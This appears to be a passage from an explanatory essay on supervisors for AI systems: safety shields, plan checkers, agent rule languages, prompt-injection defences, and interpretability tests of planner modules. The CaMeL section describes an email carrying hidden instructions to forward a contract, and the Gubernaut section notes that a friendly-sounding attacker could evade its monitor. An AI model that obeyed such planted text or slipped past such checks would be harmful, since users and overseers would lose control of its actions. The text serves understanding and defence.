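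1. It marks every state that breaks a rule, such as a full tank.
2. It marks every state from which the water could reach a marked state whatever the agent does, if the flows are as unfavourable as the model allows.
3. It repeats step 2 until it finds no more states to mark.
4. The shield blocks every action that could lead to a marked state.

The shield therefore prevents the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Three seconds at 2 litres a second would add 6 litres, which would bring a tank holding 93 litres to 99, but one holding 94 to the forbidden 100. The shield contains no information about saving energy, which the agent learns to do by itself.

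In the water-tank experiment, agents found the best policy with or without a shield, but did so significantly faster with one. A simulated car with a shield never crashed, while one without was still crashing at the end of training. However, an agent that relies on a shield may never learn to avoid unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training.

A supervisor that allows no risk can be too strict. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) simulated a delivery drone in a town where the wind had a 5% chance of pushing it sideways at each step. A shield that allowed no risk made the drone take a long detour around the buildings. Shields that allowed a 3% or 5% risk within 20 steps let it fly between the buildings, and it learned faster and earned more reward than with the strict shield or no shield.

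These limits are weaker than they look, because the shield applies them separately at each step. Könighofer and colleagues describe an agent that chooses at each of four steps between a safe action and one with a 10% chance of disaster. The designer wants the total risk to be at most 10%. The shield permits the risky action every time, because the agent could still choose only safe actions afterwards. An agent that takes the risk at all four steps has a 1 − 0.9⁴ = 34% chance of disaster. A stricter shield could track past risks, but these are hard to compute and tend to be overcautious.

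### A language model that proposes and a program that checks

In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues applied a similar division of labour to planning. A language model proposes a plan, and external checkers test it. If a checker finds a fault, such as an action whose preconditions don't hold, the program sends the criticism back to the model, which tries again. The loop ends when every checker accepts the plan or the attempts run out.

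A checker is sound if it never accepts an invalid plan. For formally described puzzles, a program can check a plan by simulating it one action at a time to see whether it reaches the goal. With up to 15 rounds of feedback from such a checker, GPT-4 solved 82% of problems in Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks, and 70% in a delivery puzzle. In larger tests, GPT-4 by itself solved about a third of Blocksworld problems.

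The score was only about 10% on the version of Blocksworld with arbitrary names. A sound checker guarantees that the system never returns an invalid plan, but it can't make the language model generate a valid one. In tests of self-checking, Stechly and colleagues found that most of the benefit remained when the program only prompted the model to try again, so the checker seems to help mainly by rejecting bad answers. The guarantee doesn't depend on the model, though stronger models should need fewer rejections.

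The checker needs a correct description of the actions and their effects. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that a language model can help write this description and people can correct it. For matters such as style, they allow softer critics, which may themselves be language models and come with no guarantee.

### Rules for software agents

*AgentSpec* (2025), by Haoyu Wang, Christopher Poskitt and Jun Sun, presents a small language for writing rules that supervise agents that use tools. Each rule has an event that triggers it, a condition to check and a response. For example, before any bank transfer, a rule can check whether the recipient is on an approved list and, if not, ask the user. An ordinary program enforces the rule, so a persuasive message can't make it skip this step.

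With rules written by people, AgentSpec prevented over 90% of unsafe actions by agents that run code and, in tests, all hazardous actions by household robots and all traffic violations by self-driving cars. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules, they caught about 87% of the risky code and 71% of the household hazards, and kept the cars within the law in five of eight scenarios. The same mechanism enforced both sets of rules, so the difference comes from how well the rules covered the dangers.

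*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, describes CaMeL, a supervisor that defends against instructions hidden in the data an agent reads. One language model reads only the user's request and turns it into a program. Another reads emails and web pages but can't use tools. A custom interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks each tool call against a policy before running it. If an email says to forward a contract to a stranger, the text can't add that step to the program. In a later version of the paper, CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. Someone has to write the policies, though, and they don't stop a dishonest email from making a summary false.

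In *Gubernaut*, Sharma (2026) put a very small controller around a language model to stop it from becoming hostile or defensive when users attack it. A second model rates each message for intensity (*I*, from 0 to 1) and tone (*v*, from −1 to 1). The controller multiplies *I* by max(0, −*v*) and a fixed constant, adds the result to a running total, and subtracts another constant. When the total is high, the controller instructs the language model to respond to the evidence and not the hostility.

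An angry message with *I* = 0.8 and *v* = −0.5 contributes 0.4 before scaling, and an emotional apology with *I* = 0.8 and *v* = 0.5 contributes nothing. The first version of the controller ignored tone, so apologies raised the total.

The evidence that the controller helps is modest. Four models each generated replies and judged the replies of all four, and the judges rated the controlled replies significantly calmer in 13 of the 16 combinations. Sharma's criterion, set in advance, required an improvement in all 16. The study compared the controller with no controller, but not with a fixed instruction to stay calm, which might work just as well. Sharma also withholds the constants. Hostile text can't reach the controller directly, but it does reach the model that supplies the ratings, so an attacker who sounds friendly could keep the total low.

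### How much variety does a supervisor need?

There is a well-known argument that a supervisor can't be much simpler than what it supervises. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics, stated the law of requisite variety in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956): "only variety can destroy variety". Variety here means the number of distinct possibilities. If different disturbances always lead to different outcomes whenever the response is the same, then

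number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances / number of responses.

Suppose an obstacle can appear at any of 12 distances from a car, and the car has three brake settings. With any one setting, each distance leaves a different gap when the car stops. The 12 distances must therefore produce at least 12 / 3 = 4 different gaps. To stop exactly 2 m short every time, the car would need 12 settings.

The switch in the Simplex example only has to keep the gap above zero, so one response (full braking) is enough if all 12 distances are above the threshold. Ashby's law limits how precisely a supervisor with a given number of responses can control an outcome. It doesn't require the supervisor to be as complex as the neural network, whose complexity mostly serves to drive well.

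The law does rule out some simple supervisors. If a lorry is about to hit the car from behind, braking may be the wrong response, and a supervisor that can only brake has no other. It would also need another sensor to tell the two dangers apart. The more goals a supervisor has to protect, and the more narrowly each is defined, the less likely a few fixed responses are to be enough.

### The specification and the model of the world

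The proof for the car assumed braking at 5 m/s². On a wet road that allows only 2.5 m/s², the car needs 90 m to stop. A switch that acts at 50 m will behave as engineers proved it would, but the car will still hit the obstacle at about 14 m/s.

Shields have the same weakness. In the method of Alshiekh and colleagues, if the environment does something that the model excludes, this counts as a win for the shield, because the shield only has to guarantee safety within the model. Könighofer and colleagues add that a shield can keep an agent out of states labelled "collision", but can't ensure that a vision system has recognised the object ahead.

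A model of the environment may also be unavailable. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the safety-relevant behaviour of the environment is usually unknown in reinforcement learning, and builds its shield from a learned model. The guarantee of *ProSh* (2025) depends on how accurately a trained network estimates risk. Both methods allow shields to be used more widely, but they move part of the difficulty into the learning that the shield was meant to make safe.

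The usual reply is that people can read a specification. The safety rules for the water tank fit on four lines, and an engineer who has never seen the agent can spot a wrong limit. Nobody can check the weights of a neural network this way. A written rule also stays the same until someone changes it, so people who disagree about it can argue over its wording.

This reply is strong for the rules themselves, but weaker for what a computer derives from them. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) points out that shields are usually large lookup tables, almost as hard to understand as the agents they restrict. Its remedy is a set of small decision trees. In the paper's example, an agent at position 3 proposes to keep its speed with an object at position 7. One tree classifies the situation as critical because the object is between 3 and 10 metres away,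 and a second shows that only braking is safe at less than 5 metres.

People reading a supervisor's rules are also better at finding wrong rules than missing ones. Someone checking the sorting system might confirm that the rules require the output to be in order without noticing that they allow the program to delete items. Experts can probably list nearly everything that matters for a tank, a sorting program or a car on a test track. But nobody has managed to write down what a user means by "clean up the PR", so developers leave that judgement to learned monitors and keep fixed rules for actions such as reaching outside a sandbox.

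## What control components are found to do when examined

An engineer can learn what a fixed rule does by reading it, but a learned module has only weights, so its name usually reflects what the designer hoped it would do. Training adjusts the whole system to score well and doesn't force the part called "planner" to plan. That part may store a draft answer or simply add computing time. Planning can also develop in a network built without a planner.

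### Four ways to test a label

- **Ablation.** Researchers remove or disable the component and measure what gets worse. The Modular Agentic Planner, for example, began to break the rules of its puzzle without its Monitor, as one would expect if the Monitor checks moves. But a drop in performance shows only that the rest of the system depended on the part. The psychologist Richard Gregory pointed out in 1961 that removing a resistor can make a radio howl, although the resistor isn't a howl suppressor. The absence of a drop is also ambiguous, because another part may do the same job.
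- **Replacement.** Researchers train the system again with a plain component of the same size. If the scores hold up, the special design wasn't responsible for them. This doesn't reveal what the original component did, and the comparison is fair only if both versions get similar data, tuning and computing.
- **Reading out.** Researchers train a probe, usually a small classifier, to predict something from the component's activity, such as the system's next move. Success shows that the information is there, but not that the system uses it. The noise of a washing machine reveals which stage it has reached, but the machine doesn't use the noise.
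- **Causal intervention.** Researchers change the activity and check whether behaviour changes as the label predicts. If a component holds a plan to go left, rewriting the plan should make the agent go right. This is usually the most informative test, but a large change can put a network into a state that never occurs in normal use. Researchers therefore need to compare it with random changes of the same size.

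### A slow planner and a fast worker

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) is a useful test case because its designers gave it an explicit planner and other researchers have since applied all four tests to it. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes two modules with the same internal structure, a high-level one for "slow, abstract planning" and a low-level one for "rapid, detailed computations". The idea came from the brain, where some regions work on slower timescales than others. HRM solves grid puzzles: very hard Sudokus, mazes, and the ARC-AGI tasks, in which the solver must infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids.

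Each module has a state, a large set of numbers that it keeps updating:

1. The low-level module updates its state twice, using the puzzle, its own state and the high-level state.
2. The high-level module updates its state once, using the low-level result.
3. Steps 1 and 2 run once more. An output layer then turns the high-level state into a completed grid.
4. The network makes another pass, starting from the states it has reached. It can make up to 16 passes.

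With 27 million parameters and about 1,000 training examples, HRM scored 40.3% on the first version of ARC-AGI, compared with 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini-high. It also solved 55% of the hard Sudokus and about 75% of the mazes, while the language models in the comparison solved none.

To support the division of labour, Wang and colleagues measured how many independent directions each state varied in. If λᵢ is the variance in direction *i*, their measure is

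(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ².

A state that varies equally in four directions scores 4, and one with variances of 9, 1, 0 and 0 scores 100 / 82, or about 1.2. In the trained network, the high-level state scored about 90 and the low-level state about 30, while in an untrained network both scored just over 40. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in published data on the mouse cortex, where activity in higher regions varies in more directions.

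This shows that training made the two states different, but it is weak evidence of planning. A module that only stored finished Sudoku grids would also need to vary in many directions. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is correlational and leave open whether the hierarchy is necessary.

### An ordinary transformer in the same place

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested HRM in August 2025 and published the results in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. HRM scored 32% on hidden tasks, which the foundation considered impressive for such a small model. The researchers then replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept the rest of the method. Without any tuning, the transformer came within about five percentage points of HRM, and the two performed about equally well when limited to one pass. HRM also uses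 more compute than a transformer with the same number of parameters, which may explain part of the remaining gap.

Most of the gains came from the repeated passes. Going from one pass to two raised accuracy by 13 points, and eight passes doubled it. Wang and colleagues had reported that HRM more than doubled the ARC-AGI score of a plain transformer. But they added both the hierarchy and the mechanism that controls repeated passes, so their comparison couldn't separate their effects.

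Most of the benefit came from using multiple passes during training, not from running more passes on the test puzzle. A network trained with up to 16 passes but limited to one at test time still beat a network trained with one pass by more than 15 points.

HRM also has to learn each task's rule in training, because at test time it receives the test grid and an identifier for the task, but not the task's worked examples. Its training data includes the worked examples of the tasks that will later test it. When ARC Prize trained HRM on those examples alone, it still scored 31%, compared with 41% after training on all the data. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports that a successor model, which also depends on task identifiers, fell to zero accuracy when the researchers replaced the identifier with a blank or random one.

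HRM's designers told ARC Prize that they had tried supplying the examples instead of identifiers. They said this worked well with larger datasets, but identifiers did much better with the small amount of ARC data. That reasonably explains the identifiers but doesn't address the comparison with the transformer. The designers don't seem to have published a separate rebuttal on the hierarchy. Fortune (2025) reported in November that they believed HRM could surpass transformers entirely.

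Later replacement tests had similar results to ARC Prize's. *Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that removing the high-level module and doubling the low-level one to eight layers gave similar performance. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) trained a transformer with a single state that it refined over 16 steps. It solved 51.4% of the hard Sudokus, slightly more than HRM, while a transformer that made one pass solved at most 0.4%. However, the 51.4% was the single-state network's best score on the 500 test puzzles among several versions saved during training, and two epochs later it solved only 25.4%. It is safer to conclude that the two designs are comparable than that the simpler one is better.

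### The planner holds the draft answer

If the high-level module isn't needed as a planner, its state may just be the current draft of the answer, as Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) argues in *Less is More*. The output layer can turn the high-level state into a Sudoku grid, but doing the same with the low-level state doesn't produce a solution. On this view, the network uses the low-level state as scratch work to improve the draft.

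The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) keeps a draft answer and scratch work but uses one two-layer network to update both. With 5 to 7 million parameters, it did better than the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) on every benchmark.

| Benchmark | HRM | TRM |
|---|---|---|
| Hard Sudokus | 55% | 87% |
| Hard mazes | 75% | 85% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 40% | 45% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 5% | 8% |

When Jolicoeur-Martineau gave the two states separate networks, as in HRM, TRM's Sudoku score fell from 87.4% to 82.4%. The training method mattered much more. HRM's training traces errors back through only the last update of each module, while TRM's traces them through a whole round of updates. Using HRM's shortcut in TRM lowered the score to 56.5%, removing nearly all of TRM's advantage over HRM.

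Two states still worked better than one in her tests, where using a single state reduced the Sudoku score to 71.9%. In *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026) suggest that this is because a slowly changing answer state makes memorising harder. In their runs, a network with a plain single state had mostly memorised its training puzzles, getting over 99% of them right but fewer than 58% of new ones.

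To get the same effect without a second state, they gave each number in a single state its own speed:

new value = (1 − *a*) × old value + *a* × network's output.

The number copies the latest output if *a* is 1, but moves only about 2% of the way toward that output if *a* is 1/49. The output layer reads only the slower half of the numbers. This network beat TRM by 3.8 points on Sudoku and 8.4 points on a set of pencil puzzles, with the same number of parameters and the same amount of computation per pass.

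A slow part is useful on these puzzles, but probably because it limits overfitting rather than because it plans. Glass and colleagues also cite a language-modelling study that found a gap between a two-speed network and a flat one, so two speeds may matter for other reasons on other tasks.

### Swapping the states

While HRM was solving one puzzle, Rodrigues and Kang replaced one of its states with the corresponding state from a different puzzle. If the high-level state contains the draft answer, replacing it should move the output towards the other puzzle's solution.

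In Sudoku, replacing the high-level state early in the run with one from another puzzle reduced the share of correct cells by about 61 percentage points, and the output shifted towards the other puzzle's clues. Replacing the low-level state at the same stage reduced the share by only about 2 points.

In mazes, the roles were different. Replacing the low-level state reduced the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 percentage points, while replacing the high-level state had little effect until the final pass. The intermediate route was mainly in the low-level module, which its designers had labelled a worker, even though route-finding most obviously calls for a planner.

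Simple ablation would not have revealed this, because setting the low-level state to zero for a single pass never lowered maze performance by more than 4.5 points. The network can presumably rebuild a missing route from the maze it is given, but a plausible route from another maze causes errors.

Probes were an even less reliable guide to function. They could tell whether a Sudoku cell broke a rule about 88% of the time, from either state. But when Rodrigues and Kang removed the directions that the probes relied on, performance changed no more than when they removed random directions. The network may not use that information, or it may also hold it in a form that survives the removal, so an accurate probe wasn't enough to locate a rule-checker.

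*Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, an earlier study that Rodrigues and Kang discuss, described HRM as a structured guesser. Rodrigues and Kang saw some orderly progress, since the high-level state settled in Sudokus that HRM solved and kept changing in those it failed. This is consistent with HRM repeatedly correcting a draft, but it isn't evidence that a separate plan guides the corrections.

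### Plans in a network without a planner

Sokoban provides the opposite case. The player pushes boxes onto targets in a small warehouse and can't pull them, so a single bad push can make a level impossible. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a recurrent network to play it, without giving the network a search procedure, a model of how boxes move or a supervisory module. It still solved more levels when it had extra time to compute before its first move, which suggested that it might be planning.

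*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports that activity in the network predicted its moves about 50 steps ahead. The plan became longer and better over the first few steps. The agent sometimes walked in circles at the start of a level, which gave the network more steps of computation before it had to push a box. Training had encouraged this behaviour, so the network had learned to delay a decision without a module for deciding how long to think.

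*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests whether the agent's plan controls its moves. For each square, probes read from the agent's internal activity the direction from which it will step onto the square and the direction in which it will push a box off it. Either answer can be "never". The researchers built levels with a short route and a longer one, then added the pattern for "never" to squares on the short route and a pattern for movement to the longer route. The agent usually took the longer route, and similar changes redirected boxes. Patterns from untrained probes worked much less well. This is strong evidence that the plan controls the moves, because specific changes to the plan produced matching changes in behaviour.

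*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains part of the mechanism. The network has "path channels", each of which covers the whole board and stands for one direction. High activity at a square in the "right" channel means that a box there will be pushed right. Learned filters, called kernels, spread this activity from square to square.

Suppose a box is on square 2 of a corridor and its target is on square 6. In simplified form, the process looks like this:

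1. Activity in the "right" channel starts at square 2, where the box is, and at square 5, from which a push to the right would reach the target.
2. One kernel extends the path forwards from square 2 to square 3. Another extends it backwards from square 5 to square 4.
3. The two halves now meet, and the channel shows a push to the right on every square from 2 to 5.

If there were a wall on square 4, negative activity there would stop the path from forming, and a path through another corridor could be selected instead.

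The network's plan is spread across the squares of the board, the direction channels and the layers, so no single part of the network is the planner. Each layer has its own version of the plan. The network also represents each box's path separately, whereas a textbook search program would compare complete arrangements of the warehouse.

The kernels come very close to what Dennett meant by an army of idiots. Each one only passes activity to a neighbouring square and none can plan, so the explanation doesn't rely on a smaller planner inside the network. The account is still partial, and plans are unusually easy to find in Sokoban because the network's activity is laid out like the board, so researchers know where to look for a route. They would have no such layout to guide them in looking for a plan for a legal negotiation.

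### A shared workspace in language models

Language models have a large body of activity with no obvious layout. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) searched this activity for something like the global workspace that some neuroscientists believe the brain has. In this neuroscientific theory, many specialised processes run in parallel without awareness, and a few items at a time enter a shared workspace where all the processes can use them.

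Sharing information is different from directing work. If someone pins a customer's cancellation to an office noticeboard, the driver and the accountant can both respond to it, but the board doesn't determine what either of them does or what people pin there. Hayes-Roth's blackboard system needed a scheduler because its blackboard also shared information without directing work.

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic built a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each word in a model's vocabulary, it finds the direction of internal activity that makes the model more likely to produce that word, now or later. The tool averages this effect over 1,000 texts to capture a general tendency to produce the word, rather than its use in one context. Only about 25 of these directions are meaningfully active at any moment, and together they account for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activity.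 The researchers call this part of the activity the J-space.

In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "soccer". The researchers then swapped the amounts of "soccer" and "rugby" in the model's activity (if they were 5 and 1, they became 1 and 5) and left everything else unchanged. The model answered "Rugby".

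They also split each concept's full representation into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it, and repeated the swap with each.

| What the researchers swapped | New item among the model's top five answers |
|---|---|
| The lens's own directions | 88% |
| The part of the concept inside the J-space | 59% |
| The part outside the J-space | 5% |
| The part outside, with the J-space held fixed | 0% |

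The part inside the J-space made up only 6% to 7% of the concept's variance, and the researchers gave every change the same strength, so the effect doesn't come from size.

The method partly builds in a connection with speech, because the lens selects directions by their effect on words. The same directions also take part in silent reasoning, which is more surprising. When the researchers told the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting, the lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones, although the model wrote neither. When they suppressed the J-space, the model still wrote fluently but had trouble with more complex reasoning.

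Much of what guides the model's behaviour is outside the J-space. When the model continued a story set in the past, it used the right tense, but the word "past" appeared in the lens only if the researchers had asked when the events took place.

This is good evidence for a shared store that affects later computation, but the experiments did not find an executive that selects what enters it. An instruction such as "concentrate on citrus fruits" puts "orange" into the J-space, and telling the model to ignore a topic also puts some of that topic there. Competition spread over the whole network might do the selecting, as in a race between possible actions.

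Gurnee and colleagues also note limits to their comparison with the brain. Their models have no clearly separate input processors, and they share information in a single pass through the layers rather than in repeated loops. The researchers can't tell whether entry to the J-space involves anything like the sudden, competitive "ignition" that the theory describes in the brain. In its basic form, the lens also misses concepts that don't correspond to a single token.

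The main results come from one model, with checks on a few others, and the researchers' employer made all of these models. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) write in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that the report changed partly in response to questions they asked while preparing their commentary. Both helped develop the brain theory, so their questions probably improved the tests, but the results would have stronger support if an independent team repeated the experiments on other companies' models.

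### Does the brain have an inhibitor?

Psychologists have argued about such labels for decades. Monsell and Driver wanted to break the executive into simple processes, but Verbruggen and colleagues object that a term such as "response inhibition" only redescribes performance. When a person stops a movement quickly, researchers credit good inhibition, but the quick stop is also their evidence for it.

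One proposal is to explain the control of action with more basic processes: detecting a signal, selecting an action and carrying it out. Suppose one person takes 250 ms to stop after a signal and another takes 300 ms. Both need 150 ms to cancel the movement, but the first notices the signal after 100 ms and the second after 150 ms. A standard test would record weaker inhibition in the second person, even though the two cancel movements equally fast.

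The same ambiguity affects evidence from the brain. In 2003, Adam Aron and colleagues reported that patients with more damage to the right inferior frontal gyrus took longer to stop a movement, which suggests that this region acts as an inhibitor. But in 2010, Adam Hampshire and colleagues found that the region also responds when people only have to notice an important signal, without stopping a movement. Damage there might therefore delay stopping by slowing detection of the signal, and calling the region an inhibitor could repeat the mistake about the howling radio.

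Some researchers answer the charge that a director of attention is a homunculus by citing evidence of such a director in the prefrontal cortex. In *Searching for the Source of Executive Attention* (2009), the philosopher Catherine Stinson argues that the evidence supports this only with untenable assumptions. A region that is active when people direct their attention could be the source of the control, but it could also be passing on a signal from elsewhere or taking part in a competition that no region directs. Even locating the director would not explain how it chooses.

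Defenders of distinct control functions reply that the labels describe real differences between abilities. In 2000, Akira Miyake, Naomi Friedman and colleagues gave nine tasks to 137 students and analysed which scores rose and fell together. Three related abilities fitted the results better than one: switching between tasks, updating memory and inhibiting habitual responses. The correlations between them ranged from 0.42 to 0.63, so the abilities overlapped but were not the same. Defenders can also cite Stuss and Shallice's patients, in whom damage to different frontal regions caused different problems. A label can also be useful before anyone knows the mechanism, as the word "gene" was for decades before biologists knew what genes were made of.

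This is a good argument against a single, undivided executive, but it gives weaker support for a separate "inhibition" component. In later work, Miyake and Friedman found that once they accounted for an ability common to all the tasks, no ability specific to inhibition remained, though abilities specific to updating and switching did. Patterns in test scores can therefore be evidence against a label as well as for it. They can't show how the brain updates its memory or switches tasks. Explaining that requires a model of the process, such as a gate or a race, and an intervention to test it.
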